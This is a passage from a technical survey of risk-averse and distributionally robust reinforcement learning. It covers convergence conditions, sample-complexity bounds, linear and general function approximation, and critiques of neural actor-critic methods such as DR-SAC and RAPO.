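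The updates balance when the average of u over the TD errors is zero, and this condition defines the shortfall of r + γV(s'). Because the utility u acts on the whole TD error, the update accounts for random rewards as well as random next states. For the expectile with k = 3, u triples negative errors, and the risky action has a value of 7.5. At this value, a success (probability 0.9) raises the estimate by 2.5 times the step size and a failure (probability 0.1) lowers it by 22.5 times the step size, so the expected change is zero.

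Shen and colleagues prove convergence if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the steps shrink at the usual rate, and the slope of u stays between two positive constants. The slope condition makes u act like a variable step size. If the slopes lie between l and L, a step of size a ≤ 1/L multiplies the distance between two Q-functions by at most 1 − al(1−γ). An exponential utility, which gives entropic risk, violates the condition because its slope ranges from zero to infinity, so Shen and colleagues truncate it for large errors. Truncation also matters in practice because, at β = 0.2, the utility turns the TD error of −7.53 from a failure of the risky action into −17.5.

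The proof doesn't need u to be concave. Shen and colleagues use this to model 30 people's choices in an investment game, with a u that could be concave or convex, separately for positive and negative TD errors. This model fit the choices far better than ordinary Q-learning or a version that applied a utility only to the reward. Most players were risk-averse about positive TD errors and risk-seeking about negative ones.

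The method covers entropic risk and expectiles but not CVaR, which is not a shortfall of this kind, so learning CVaR requires the threshold.

### An approximation for small ambiguity sets

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, replace the robust backup with one that is easier to sample. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square distance. A KL ball of small radius δ therefore behaves like a chi-square ball of radius 2δ, whose worst case is a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

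Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ (mean of V(s') − √(2δ) × standard deviation of V(s'))

At δ = 0.044, this gives the risky action 8.11, while the exact worst case is 8.

The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is not monotone, so the three-line convergence proof doesn't apply. A direct argument still works for small δ. If two value functions differ by at most c in every state, their means differ by at most c. Their standard deviations differ by at most the standard deviation of the difference, which is also at most c. The backup is therefore a contraction if

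γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1

This severely limits δ, to at most about 0.0062 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. At δ = 0.006, the risky action's score falls only from 9 to 8.67.

The fixed point is close to the exact robust Q-function. A single approximate backup is wrong by at most γδ times the span of the approximate Q-function, and accumulation over steps divides this by 1−γ:

largest error ≤ γδ/(1−γ) × span

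At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.006, this is 5.4% of the span. More data doesn't reduce it because it comes from the approximation.

The standard deviation of V(s') is nonlinear in P, but one sample per update is enough to estimate it. The means of V(s') and V(s')² are linear in P, so the algorithm tracks them with running averages on a fast time scale and computes the standard deviation from them. It updates Q on a slow time scale. A small constant added to the variance keeps the square root smooth where the next state is certain.

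Wang and Zhang prove that after n rounds the error is of order 1/√n, the best rate one can expect from averaging. Earlier one-sample methods had either no proven rate or a slower one. If the best action in each state is unique, the scaled error also approaches a normal distribution with a known covariance. This central limit theorem could eventually give confidence intervals for a robust value, but that requires a way to estimate the covariance during learning, which they leave open. The algorithm also samples every state and action in each round, so it still needs a simulator.

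In their inventory experiment, the approximation error grew roughly linearly with δ, as the theory predicts. In 1,000 repeated runs, a region designed to contain 95% of the errors contained 92.8%. These runs used γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, where γ(1 + √(2δ)) is 1.013, so the contraction theorem doesn't cover them or any of the radii they tried at γ = 0.9. The theorem's condition is probably too strict because it allows for violations of monotonicity that seldom happen. The approximate backup behaves monotonically, and shrinks distances by γ, as long as no next-state value is more than 1/√(2δ) standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.2 standard deviations at δ = 0.1.

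### How many samples a robust policy needs

A learner with a simulator and enough memory can avoid most of these difficulties by using the robust version of the model-based method that Deng and colleagues apply to CVaR. With N samples for each state-action pair, the bias in estimating a smooth operator is of order 1/N, negligible beside the noise, which is of order 1/√N. Chen and colleagues report that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, model-based methods reach the best possible sample complexity in settings where standard Q-learning does not.

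In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) ask whether robustness makes the model-based problem harder. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ is the radius of the ball, and the goal is a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best. The table lists sample counts as multiples of SA/ε², omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Samples that every method needs | Samples that suffice |
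|---|---|---|
| Standard, no ambiguity | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)³ |
| Total variation, σ below about 1−γ | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)³ |
| Total variation, larger σ | 1/((1−γ)²σ) | 1/((1−γ)²σ) |
| Chi-square, σ below about 1−γ | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)⁴ |
| Chi-square, σ about 1 | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/(1−γ)⁴ |
| Chi-square, σ above about 1/(1−γ) | σ | σ/(1−γ)⁴ |

At γ = 0.99, the multiple is a million for the standard problem, 100,000 with a total-variation ball of radius 0.1, and 100 million with a chi-square ball of radius 1.

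Total variation helps because the adversary shortens the effective horizon. From any state, it can move probability σ to the worst state at every step. The next-state distributions from any two states therefore overlap by at least σ, and the best and worst robust values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this bound is about 9, compared with 100 without the adversary. The smaller range of values reduces sampling error. The dual formula adds no further noise, because its penalty depends on the radius and the values but not on the estimated probabilities. This advantage depends on having a simulator, because an agent that has to explore may never visit the worst state.

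The chi-square ball has the opposite effect because its adversary magnifies small probabilities. It can raise a failure probability p to p + √(σp(1−p)), so with σ = 1 a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.109. If the learner estimates p as 0.011, the worst case becomes 0.115, and the error is almost six times larger than the error in the estimate. A total-variation adversary raises p to p + σ, which leaves the error unchanged.

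This magnification cancels the usual advantage of rare failures, which is that an ordinary learner can estimate their probability p with a small sampling error of about √(p/n). After the chi-square adversary has acted, the error is about √(σ/4n), however small p is. In the hardest standard problems, failures have a probability of about (1−γ)/3 per step. The variance is then larger by a factor of about σ/(1−γ), which matches the additional 1/(1−γ) in the table at σ = 1. CVaR at a fixed level has the same additional factor.

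The theory of the chi-square ball is incomplete away from σ = 1. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 100, the lower bound is about 100 and the upper bound is about 10 billion, while the standard problem requires about a million. The lower bound exceeds the standard requirement again only when σ is above about 1/(1−γ)³. Between the region near σ = 1 and that threshold, nobody has shown whether a chi-square ball makes learning harder or easier.

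## Linear and general function approximation

All the sample counts so far grow with the number of state-action pairs. A robot whose state is a list of joint angles almost never visits the same state twice, so it can't learn a separate value for each one. The usual remedy is to describe each state by d numbers called features and to approximate its value by a weighted sum:

V(s) ≈ w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

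The learner then estimates only d weights. A backup usually produces values that no choice of weights can match, so after each backup the learner picks the closest weighted sum by least squares. This projection can prevent the convergence that monotonicity and translation invariance otherwise guarantee.

### A projected backup that diverges

Suppose a process has two states, exposed and normal. From either one, it moves to the exposed state with probability 0.1 and to the normal state otherwise. There are no rewards, so both states have value 0. The only feature is 3 in the exposed state and 1 in the normal state, so a linear approximation with weight w gives them values 3w and w, which are exact when w = 0.

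Start from w = −1, with CVaR at 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The values are −3 and −1, and the worst fifth of next states is half exposed and half normal, so the backup gives 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 in both states. The least-squares fit, with each state weighted by how often the process visits it, is

w = −1.8 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = −1.2

Every further round multiplies w by 1.2, so the values go to minus infinity. With the ordinary expectation, each round multiplies w by 0.72 and the method converges. The CVaR version also converges if it starts from a positive w, so a test run from an optimistic start would not reveal the problem.

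Neither the maximum norm nor the root-mean-square norm shrinks through both the CVaR and least-squares steps. CVaR never increases the largest value difference, but here it raises the root-mean-square size of the values from 1.34 to 2. Least squares never increases the root-mean-square size, but it turns a target of −1.8 in the exposed state into −3.6.

### When projection is safe

The composition does converge if the risk backup also contracts in the norm that least squares uses,

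‖f‖_d = √(Σ d(s) f(s)²)

where d(s) is the share of the data that comes from state s. Suppose the learner evaluates a fixed deterministic policy and d is that policy's stationary distribution, meaning the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Rawat gives the ordinary case, in which the backup is a γ-contraction in this norm and projection keeps it one.

For a risk backup, let Δ = V − W, and let Λ = q/P be the ratio by which the adversary reweights next states. The dual representation and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

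|ρ(V) − ρ(W)| ≤ E_P[Λ|Δ|] ≤ √(E_P[Λ²]) × √(E_P[Δ²])

L₂ denotes the largest value of √(E_P[Λ²]) over the models the adversary may choose. Squaring and averaging over the current state leaves L₂² times the average of Δ² at the next state. Since d is stationary, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so this average is ‖Δ‖_d². The backup therefore multiplies distances by at most γL₂, and the projected backup contracts if γL₂ < 1.

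For CVaR, the average of Λ² is at most 1/α. The factor is therefore γ/√α, and projection is safe when α exceeds γ². The table gives the results of the same calculation for other operators.

| Operator | Factor | Safe at γ = 0.9 | Safe at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | γ/√α | α > 0.81 | α > 0.98 |
| Mean, with weight λ on CVaR at 0.2 | γ√(1 + 4λ²) | λ < 0.24 | λ < 0.07 |
| Mean, with weight λ on the expected worst of two draws | γ√(1 + λ²/3) | λ < 0.84 | λ < 0.25 |
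| Chi-square ball of radius δ | γ√(1 + δ) | δ < 0.23 | δ < 0.02 |

These limits allow little caution. In the running example at γ = 0.9, the risky action scores 8.77 under CVaR at 0.81 and 8.04 with a weight of 0.24 on CVaR at 0.2, so neither changes the choice. A chi-square ball of radius 0.23 lowers the score to 7.56, which changes the choice. Total-variation balls have no finite L₂, because the adversary can move probability to a state that is arbitrarily rare under P.

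The condition is far from necessary in the two-state example, which converges for every α above 0.3. But no weaker condition on α and γ alone can guarantee convergence for all problems. In one counterexample, each state in a chain leads to the next with probability α and otherwise to a rest state, from which the process eventually restarts. The feature is 0 in the rest state and grows by a factor of 1/√α at each step along the chain. When the weight w is negative, the worst α fraction of outcomes is always the step along the chain. With n steps, each round multiplies w by γ/√α × n/(n+1), which exceeds 1 for a long enough chain whenever α < γ². At α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, four steps are enough.

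Even inside the safe range, the error can be large. Projection methods have an error of at most 1/(1 − contraction factor) times that of the best weighted sum of the features. At γ = 0.9, this multiplier is 10 for the expectation and 19.5 for CVaR at 0.9. The bound also holds only for a fixed policy. When the learner also improves its policy, its data no longer come from the stationary distribution of the policy it is evaluating, and even ordinary Q-learning with features can diverge.

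### Density ratios

The first conditions of this kind came from robust planning. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, let the data come from a different policy, with transition probabilities P̂, and assumed that for some β below 1

γP(s'|s) ≤ βP̂(s'|s)

for every model P in the ambiguity set and every pair of states. They proved that the projected robust backup is then a β-contraction. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, carried the assumption over to coherent risk measures, to estimate the value function that guides their policy updates. For CVaR it requires α > γ, which is stricter than α > γ² because it limits the largest ratio rather than the mean square.

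The mean-square condition can allow a much larger ambiguity set than the density-ratio condition. Suppose a price rises or falls, each with probability 0.5, under the nominal model. At γ = 0.9, the density-ratio condition allows the probability of a rise to range from 0.44 to 0.56, while the mean-square condition allows 0.26 to 0.74. At γ = 0.99, the ranges are 0.495 to 0.505 and 0.43 to 0.57, respectively.

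Tamar, Xu and Mannor call their assumption quite restrictive, and report that iteration may diverge if the assumption fails in a single state, even when the learner stores that state's value exactly. The assumption does not have to hold for transitions into terminal states, whose value is known. This helps with stopping problems, such as deciding when to exercise an option, because the assumption holds for every policy if it holds for data from a policy that never stops. In their option-pricing experiment, the robust policy earned more than the nominal one in the worst runs and less in the best.

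They also point out that averagers avoid the condition. An averager is a fitting method that sets each state's value to a weighted average of the targets, as when the learner groups similar states and gives each group one value. Averaging never increases the largest difference between two sets of targets, so it preserves the sup-norm contraction for any γ and any monotone, translation-invariant ρ. In the two-state example, one value shared by both states would shrink to 0.9 times its previous size each round. But averagers can't extrapolate, so they need data near every state that matters.

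Later work kept similar restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) assumes a limit on the discount factor because it is unclear which weighting of states would make the projected robust backup a contraction. In *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023), convergence of temporal-difference learning depends on a "distortion coefficient" of the risk measure.

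### Freezing the target

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, prove a bound that holds for every γ below 1 without requiring the projected backup to contract. Their algorithm divides a single run of experience into blocks. Within each block, it holds the old Q-function fixed while it estimates that function's robust backup and fits new weights to the result, and then it replaces the old Q-function.

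The analysis uses the exact backup's contraction in the sup norm. If the fit differs from the exact backup by at most e at every state and action, then

new error ≤ γ × old error + e

so the error settles at or below e/(1−γ). The difficulty is now in e, which is a largest error, while least squares controls only an average one. It also has to be small for every function the algorithm might meet on the way, so it isn't enough that the features can represent the optimal Q-function.

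The algorithm clips values to the range that the rewards allow, which is −10 to 10 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9. In the two-state example, where e is large, clipping stops the CVaR iteration from diverging, but the iteration settles at values of −10 and −4.29 in states that are worth 0. The theorem therefore replaces a condition on the discount factor with a condition on the features. This is often preferable, because a designer can add features but can't choose how far ahead the task requires the agent to look.

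### Why linear transitions are not enough

In a linear Markov decision process, the closure error e is zero for the ordinary backup. Such a process has d next-state distributions μ₁, …, μ_d, called factors, and the features of a state-action pair say how to mix them:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ φ_j(s,a) μ_j(s')

The φ_j(s,a) are non-negative and sum to 1, and the reward is also linear in them. The expected next-state value is then Σ φ_j(s,a) E_{μ_j}[V], which is linear in the features for any V.

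This linearity fails when ρ is nonlinear. Suppose factor 1 always leads to a state worth 10 and factor 2 to a state worth 0, so that an action with features (1−p, p) fails with probability p. Its expected next-state value, 10(1−p), is linear in p. Its CVaR at level 0.2 is 10 at p = 0, 5 at p = 0.1 and 0 for all p ≥ 0.2, and no pair of weights on the features reproduces these values.

### Risk feature by feature

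One way round this is to assume that the risk itself is linear in the features. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define a multipattern process, in which the risk of an action's next state is

Σ φ_j(s,a) ρ_j(V)

and each ρ_j is an unknown coherent risk measure. If every ρ_j is an expectation, this is a linear Markov decision process.

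They combine the assumption with "mini-batch" risk measures. In the reward convention, the simplest is the expected worst of N sampled next-state values. The average of a plug-in estimate is normally a biased version of the intended risk, but here it is the objective, so N samples from the same state and action give an unbiased target. Their optimistic least-squares method has a regret of order

d^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K

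up to logarithms. The factor N^(H−1) compounds because the expected worst of N draws has an average-norm constant of N. At H = 5 it is 16 for N = 2, and 160,000 for N = 20.

Linear transitions do not guarantee this assumption, because the expected worst of two draws is then quadratic in the features. In the example it is 10(1−p)², or 8.1 at p = 0.1, while a linear rule that is exact for each factor gives 9. The assumption holds without error if every state-action pair has its own feature, but then the features do not reduce the number of parameters.

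The other way is to define the ambiguity set through the factors. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) credits Liu and Xu with the construction, which researchers call d-rectangular. The adversary may replace each factor μ_j by any distribution within a total-variation radius of it, but may not change the mixing weights. Because the weights are never negative, the adversary does best by making every factor as bad as possible for V, whichever state and action the agent is in. The robust backup is then

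Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ φ_j(s,a) × min over q_j of E_{q_j}[V]

which is linear in the features for every V. The learner needs to solve only d worst-case problems instead of one for every state-action pair.

In both constructions, the agent is risk-neutral about which factor occurs and cautious only about the outcome within that factor. A designer could describe the risky action by the two deterministic factors above, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Neither factor has any risk, so applying CVaR to each one gives the action a value of 9 at any level. If the action instead has its own factor, its CVaR at level 0.2 is 5. With total-variation balls of radius 0.1, the action's value is 8.1 under the first description and 8 under the second. The choice of features, which affects only accuracy in the ordinary problem, therefore also changes the agent's objective here.

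Learning these models can be sample-efficient. According to *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) proved a regret bound of order dH min(1/σ, H)√K for a single agent with total-variation radius σ, if the data cover the features well. Their lower bound is smaller by a factor of √H. At H = 10, the upper bound is five times smaller with a radius of 0.5 than with a radius of 0.1, because a stronger adversary narrows the range of robust values.

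A planner who knows the model can sometimes avoid fitting the value function by regression. Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, treat finite-horizon problems with linear transitions and costs and continuous states, such as portfolio holdings. Their method iteratively tightens a bound on the value function. It relies on linear dynamics, which most learning problems lack.

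### Fitting the dual variable by regression

Without linear structure, the learner must solve a separate worst-case problem for every state-action pair. The dual form reduces each problem to a search over a threshold η, but a learner with continuous states sees each pair at most once and can't tune a threshold for it. In 2022, Panaganti and co-authors proposed treating the threshold as a function g(s,a) and fitting it to all the data at once, for total-variation sets and offline data (a fixed dataset that the learner can't extend).

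For CVaR at 0.2, the learner chooses the g that maximises the average over the data of

g(s,a) − 5 max(g(s,a) − V(s'), 0)

An unrestricted g can equal the best threshold at every pair, so with enough data the maximum equals the average CVaR over the pairs in the data. The learner then fits a new Q-function by ordinary regression to r + γ times this expression and repeats the two steps.

If the class of functions for g is too small, the estimate is too low, which is at least an error on the cautious side. Suppose half the data come from the risky action and half from the safe one, and g must be the same for both. The best shared threshold is 8, which gives the safe action its correct value of 8 but gives the risky one 4 instead of 5.

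If the function class for g is too large, the backup underestimates risk. When g is flexible enough to memorise the data and each state-action pair occurs only once, the best threshold for each sample is the observed V(s'). The penalty then vanishes, the target becomes the ordinary one, and the risky action scores 9 on average. This is the same one-sample bias as before, and more data removes it only if each threshold must fit many samples.

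Mandal and colleagues fit the dual variable in the same way for chi-square balls, whose dual contains the square root of an expected squared shortfall z. They remove the root with the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }

For fixed u, the right side is linear in z, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate. The algorithm learns both η and u as functions of the state and action. Small values of u make the updates unstable, so the algorithm keeps u above a floor, which adds a bias proportional to the floor. Reaching accuracy ε requires shrinking the floor with ε, and the proven bound on the number of transitions grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with the usual 1/ε². The higher power comes from the size of the gradients when u is small, and no lower bound shows that it is necessary.

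### Covering numbers

The earlier count of 185 samples for the risky action's expectation, with 95% probability, assumes a value function V chosen before the samples were drawn. In fitted methods, V comes from earlier regressions on the same data, so it may be a function for which those samples are misleading. The learner therefore needs a uniform bound, which holds for every V the regressions could have produced.

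If there are N possible functions and the error bound for each fails with probability at most 0.05/N, the chance that any of the bounds fails is at most 0.05. This changes log(1/0.05) in the sample count to log(N/0.05), a small increase. A class of weighted sums contains infinitely many functions, but many are almost the same. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list, and the covering number is the length of the shortest such list.

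For example, a linear class might have ten weights between −10 and 10 and non-negative features that sum to 1. A grid of weights with spacing 0.1 contains about 200¹⁰, or 10²³, combinations, and every function in the class is within 0.05 of a function on the grid in every state. The natural logarithm of 10²³ is only 53, so the sample count rises from 185 to about 2,800. This logarithm grows in proportion to the number of weights, d, so sample bounds for linear classes depend on d and not on the number of states.

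A monotone, translation-invariant ρ suits this covering argument because it never increases the largest difference between two value functions. If they are within 0.05 of each other everywhere, so are their risk values, and a cover of the value functions therefore gives an equally fine cover of the risk values. When the learner also fits a dual function g, the bound must hold for every pair of V and g, so the logarithms of the two covering numbers add.

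For the ordinary backup, the sampling error (P̂ − P)V splits exactly into (P̂ − P)V⋆, where V⋆ does not depend on the data, and (P̂ − P)(V − V⋆), which shrinks as V approaches V⋆. Only the second part needs a uniform bound. A nonlinear ρ has no such exact split, so proofs usually apply the uniform bound to the whole error. Mandal and colleagues avoid the uniform bound by using fresh data for each block. They freeze the target before they collect the block's data, so the value function is fixed relative to those data and they need no cover. However, they can use each transition in only one block.

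### The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension

An online learner also has to decide where to collect data. With a table it can add a bonus for rarely visited pairs, but visit counts mean little when every state is new. Ghosh and colleagues, in their paper on general function approximation, instead keep a set of Q-functions that are still plausible. Each episode has four steps:

1. Choose the plausible function that predicts the highest value at the starting state.
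2. Act greedily on it for one episode and add the transitions to the data.
3. Refit the dual functions by regression.
4. Discard every function whose squared error against the estimated robust backup is too far above the smallest achievable one.

If the chosen function was too optimistic, its errors appear along the path the agent took, and the learner discards it. How often this can happen depends on how many different ways the remaining functions can be wrong. A robust Bellman residual is the difference between a candidate function and the robust backup of its successor. A policy is informative if some residual has a large average along it despite having small averages along earlier policies. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which every policy is informative given those before it. For d-rectangular linear models, it is of order d, up to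 logarithms.

The theorem assumes that the function class is closed under the robust backup, that the dual class contains nearly optimal thresholds, and that the adversary stays within the states that P can reach. With D for the dimension and B for a bound on the dual expression, the regret is of order

HB√(DK)

times the square root of the logarithm of the two class sizes, where a covering number replaces the size of an infinite class. For linear models with total-variation sets this gives dH² min(H, 1/σ)√K, a factor of H more than Liu, Wang and Xu's bound. The theorem also adds the dual class's approximation error to the regret only once. An error that persists in every backup can cost something in every episode, so the bound is reliable at most when that error is zero.

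The problem with chi-square sets is more serious. Ghosh and colleagues state that a table has dimension of order SA, which would make their regret bound √K times a polynomial in S, A and H. The chain that contradicts their chi-square theorem for tables also contradicts this bound. In training, the chain continues with probability 1/4 at each of n steps, but the adversary can make it continue with probability 1.

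The dimension measures average residuals along the learner's policies under the nominal model, but the loss in robust value weights those residuals by how often the worst-case model visits each state. In the chain, an error in the value of the last state contributes only 4⁻ⁿ of its size to the nominal average but its full size to the loss in robust value. A bound for general function classes therefore needs something like the visitation ratio C of He and colleagues, which is 4ⁿ here. Multiplying the stated regret by √C would remove the contradiction.

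## Neural-network critics trained with robust or risk-averse targets

A designer who uses a linear value function has to choose its features, which is hard for a walking robot. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which learn their own features. An actor-critic method trains a critic, which estimates Q(s,a), and an actor, which is the policy. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s'), the critic's training target is

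y = r + γV(s')

and the critic takes a gradient step that reduces (Q(s,a) − y)². The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. V(s') usually comes from a target network, a copy that changes slowly so that the critic doesn't chase its own latest errors. To make the method robust or risk-averse, a designer replaces V(s') with a worst case or a risk measure.

### Which guarantees survive

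The exact backup is still a contraction, but the network only approximates it. The convergence proof for frozen targets requires a small error at every state and action, which a few gradient steps on a small batch don't ensure.

*Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) bounds the critic's average squared error and the robust return of the final policy for four families of rectangular ambiguity sets. The bounds have separate terms for the bias of the nonlinear target and for errors in the nominal model. However, the critic's error is averaged over the current policy's states and actions, so its bound doesn't apply to a critic that learns from old data.

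Hafsi and colleagues explain that changing the actor's policy can also change the worst-case model, so the usual derivation of the policy gradient doesn't apply directly. If the worst-case model is unique, they recover the ordinary formula with that model held fixed. The gradient then averages over the states the agent would visit under that model, and nominal data may contain few of them.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, prove that small steps along the ordinary policy gradient with a risk-averse Q-function converge to an optimal policy when states and actions are finite and the values are exact. This holds for any weighting that gives every state some weight. Each step raises the average Q-value in every state, so by monotonicity the new policy is at least as good everywhere.

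### Soft actor-critic with a Kullback–Leibler adversary

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard method for continuous actions that pays the agent a bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, combine it with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball of radius δ around each nominal transition distribution. Their method learns from a fixed dataset. With τ as the weight of the bonus, the robust soft backup is

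V(s) = average over a of { Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) }

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over q in the ball of E_q[V(s')]

By the dual form derived earlier, the minimum equals the largest value of ρ_β(V) − δ/β over β. Cui and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and exact values, alternating this backup with SAC's policy update converges to the robust optimum.

With continuous states, the learner can't search for a separate β at every state-action pair, so a second network predicts 1/β from s and a. The dual also contains the logarithm of an expectation over next states, while the dataset holds only one next state per pair. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data, to generate several next states for any pair. One round of training has five steps:

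1. Update the autoencoder on recorded transitions and generate next states for a batch of pairs.
2. Adjust the dual network with five gradient steps to raise the average of ρ_β(V) − δ/β.
3. Fit the V-network to the first formula above, taking the lowest Q-value among several critics.
4. Fit each critic to the robust target.
5. Update the policy as in ordinary SAC, towards actions with a high lowest Q-value and a high bonus.

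The experiments cover five simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a lunar lander, a robot arm (Reacher) and a running robot (HalfCheetah). Each dataset has a million transitions from a trained policy that acts at random 30% or 50% of the time. The tests change physical parameters, add noise to observations or replace some actions with random ones. The baselines include SAC, fitted Q-iteration (FQI) and RFQI, a robust version of FQI by Panaganti and co-authors that uses total variation, but not domain randomisation or adversarial training.

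DR-SAC's gains over other methods vary widely. When the lander's engine power changes by 20%, DR-SAC scores 240 and every other method scores below 180. With 30% less power, it scores 9.8 times as much as SAC, though the ratio is probably that large because SAC scores near zero. On the pendulum, it does 35% better than SAC when the length changes by 20%. On HalfCheetah, it stays above 6,300 as the damping of the back joints varies by up to 50%, while SAC falls below 5,950, a gap of about 6%.

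Cui and colleagues do not report how many training seeds they used, and their error bands show the spread across 50 test episodes, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller gaps. They also tried three to ten values of δ on each task and kept the most robust, while SAC has no such setting. RFQI used the same value of δ as its total-variation radius, but equal radii don't make the methods equally cautious. In the running example, a radius of 0.75 raises the worst-case chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.60 in a KL ball and to 0.85 in a total-variation ball.

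Training takes at most about 2.5 times as long as SAC in the tasks below, which list minutes on one graphics card.

| Task | SAC | DR-SAC | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 2 | 4 | 7 | 93 |
| Lunar lander | 16 | 36 | 17 | 238 |
| Robot arm | 13 | 32 | 14 | 159 |

RFQI is slow because each update takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit the dual function. Solving for β separately at every state-action pair is even slower. On the pendulum, this took 260 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for the dual network, and gave similar robustness.

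### A ball around a single outcome

In the pendulum, arm and running-robot tasks, the state and action determine the next state. With a perfect nominal model, the KL ball would contain only that model, and the robust target would equal the ordinary one. Any caution in these tasks must therefore come from the spread of the autoencoder's samples, which is its prediction error.

The robust target may still be useful when the dataset is fixed. A learner should distrust actions whose consequences it can't predict, and the target lowers their value when the predicted outcomes differ in value. But the KL radius δ then no longer measures how far the physics may change. A longer pendulum moves to next states that have zero probability under the original physics, so its dynamics lie outside every KL ball around the true nominal model. The robust guarantee therefore doesn't explain the measured gains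 under changed physics.

### An ensemble of simulators

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, deliberately create the spread by running several deterministic simulators with different masses, frictions and other parameters, and treat the mixture as the nominal model. Their method, RAPO, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh runs and limits how far each update can move the policy.

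RAPO acts against the policy in two ways. For each recorded state and action, it draws next states from the ensemble and computes the KL target, r + γ(ρ_β(V) − δ/β). A network called AdvNet predicts β, and a bisection search then adjusts the prediction to match the KL budget. RAPO also changes how often it uses each simulator. It scores simulator k by the average value h_k of the next states it produces, then gives it a weight proportional to

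(prior weight) × exp(−b h_k)

where a second KL budget sets b. Simulators in which the policy does badly therefore appear more often.

The bisection is essential because AdvNet's loss, as printed, minimises the target, while the dual is a maximum over β. Without this correction, minimising the loss would push β towards 0 and the target towards minus infinity.

Kim and Sreenath compare RAPO with plain PPO and three alternatives on four simulated robots, with five seeds each. They scale mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, a wider range than the 0.8 to 1.2 used in training. Domain randomisation trains PPO on simulators drawn at random from the training range. RARL trains a second agent to disturb the first. EPOpt trains on the worst-scoring runs from a range of simulators.

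On the walking robot Walker2d, RAPO's return stays close to PPO's inside the training range. Outside that range, RAPO's return declines only modestly, while PPO's collapses. Domain randomisation delays the decline, RARL is unstable and EPOpt is overly cautious. Without its simulator weights, RAPO loses robustness at the extremes. Without both the weights and AdvNet, it reduces to PPO on the uniform mixture, which is domain randomisation, and its return drops fastest.

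The ablation without AdvNet is harder to interpret. According to the main text, this variant computes β for the same target using a search with few iterations, but the appendix describes a search for the simulator weights. If the main text is right, the ablation compares two ways of computing a robust target and doesn't show what the target itself contributes.

In the second experiment, a quadrotor carries a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighs up to 0.25 kg and the cable is up to 0.5 m long. The harder test uses 0.5 kg and 1 m, with disturbance ranges twice as large. The table gives the tracking error in centimetres.

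| Measure | PPO | Domain randomisation | EPOpt | RARL | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the training range | 7.5 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Error in the harder test | 18.2 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Crashes in the harder test | 40% | 12% | 16% | 25% | 0% |

RAPO's error is 0.1 cm higher than PPO's in familiar conditions and roughly half of PPO's in the harder test. The errors cover only flights that didn't crash, which favors methods that crash often. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. If RAPO's rate did come from 20 flights, its zero crashes are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

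The harder test again lies outside the assumed uncertainty set, because a KL adversary can reweight the simulators in the ensemble but cannot add a heavier load than any of them contains. The gain therefore comes from a policy that generalises well. The test also fixes the physics for a whole episode, while the adversary in the backup can change it at every step, as Kim and Sreenath acknowledge.

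The comparison matches the number of recorded runs but not the total amount of simulation, because RAPO also queries the simulators for several next states at every recorded step (between 4 and 32 in a sensitivity test). All runs in that test finished within 45 minutes, but Kim and Sreenath don't test whether domain randomisation would catch up if it were given the same amount of simulation.

### A critic with a risk measure

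Luo and Delage's method uses neural networks instead of tables and has no ambiguity set. One version uses the expectile update and the other uses the fast-adapting CVaR threshold, both described earlier. Both versions learn from stored transitions and put the random reward inside the risk measure. The actor averages over all its actions instead of using only the recorded one, so old data remain usable.

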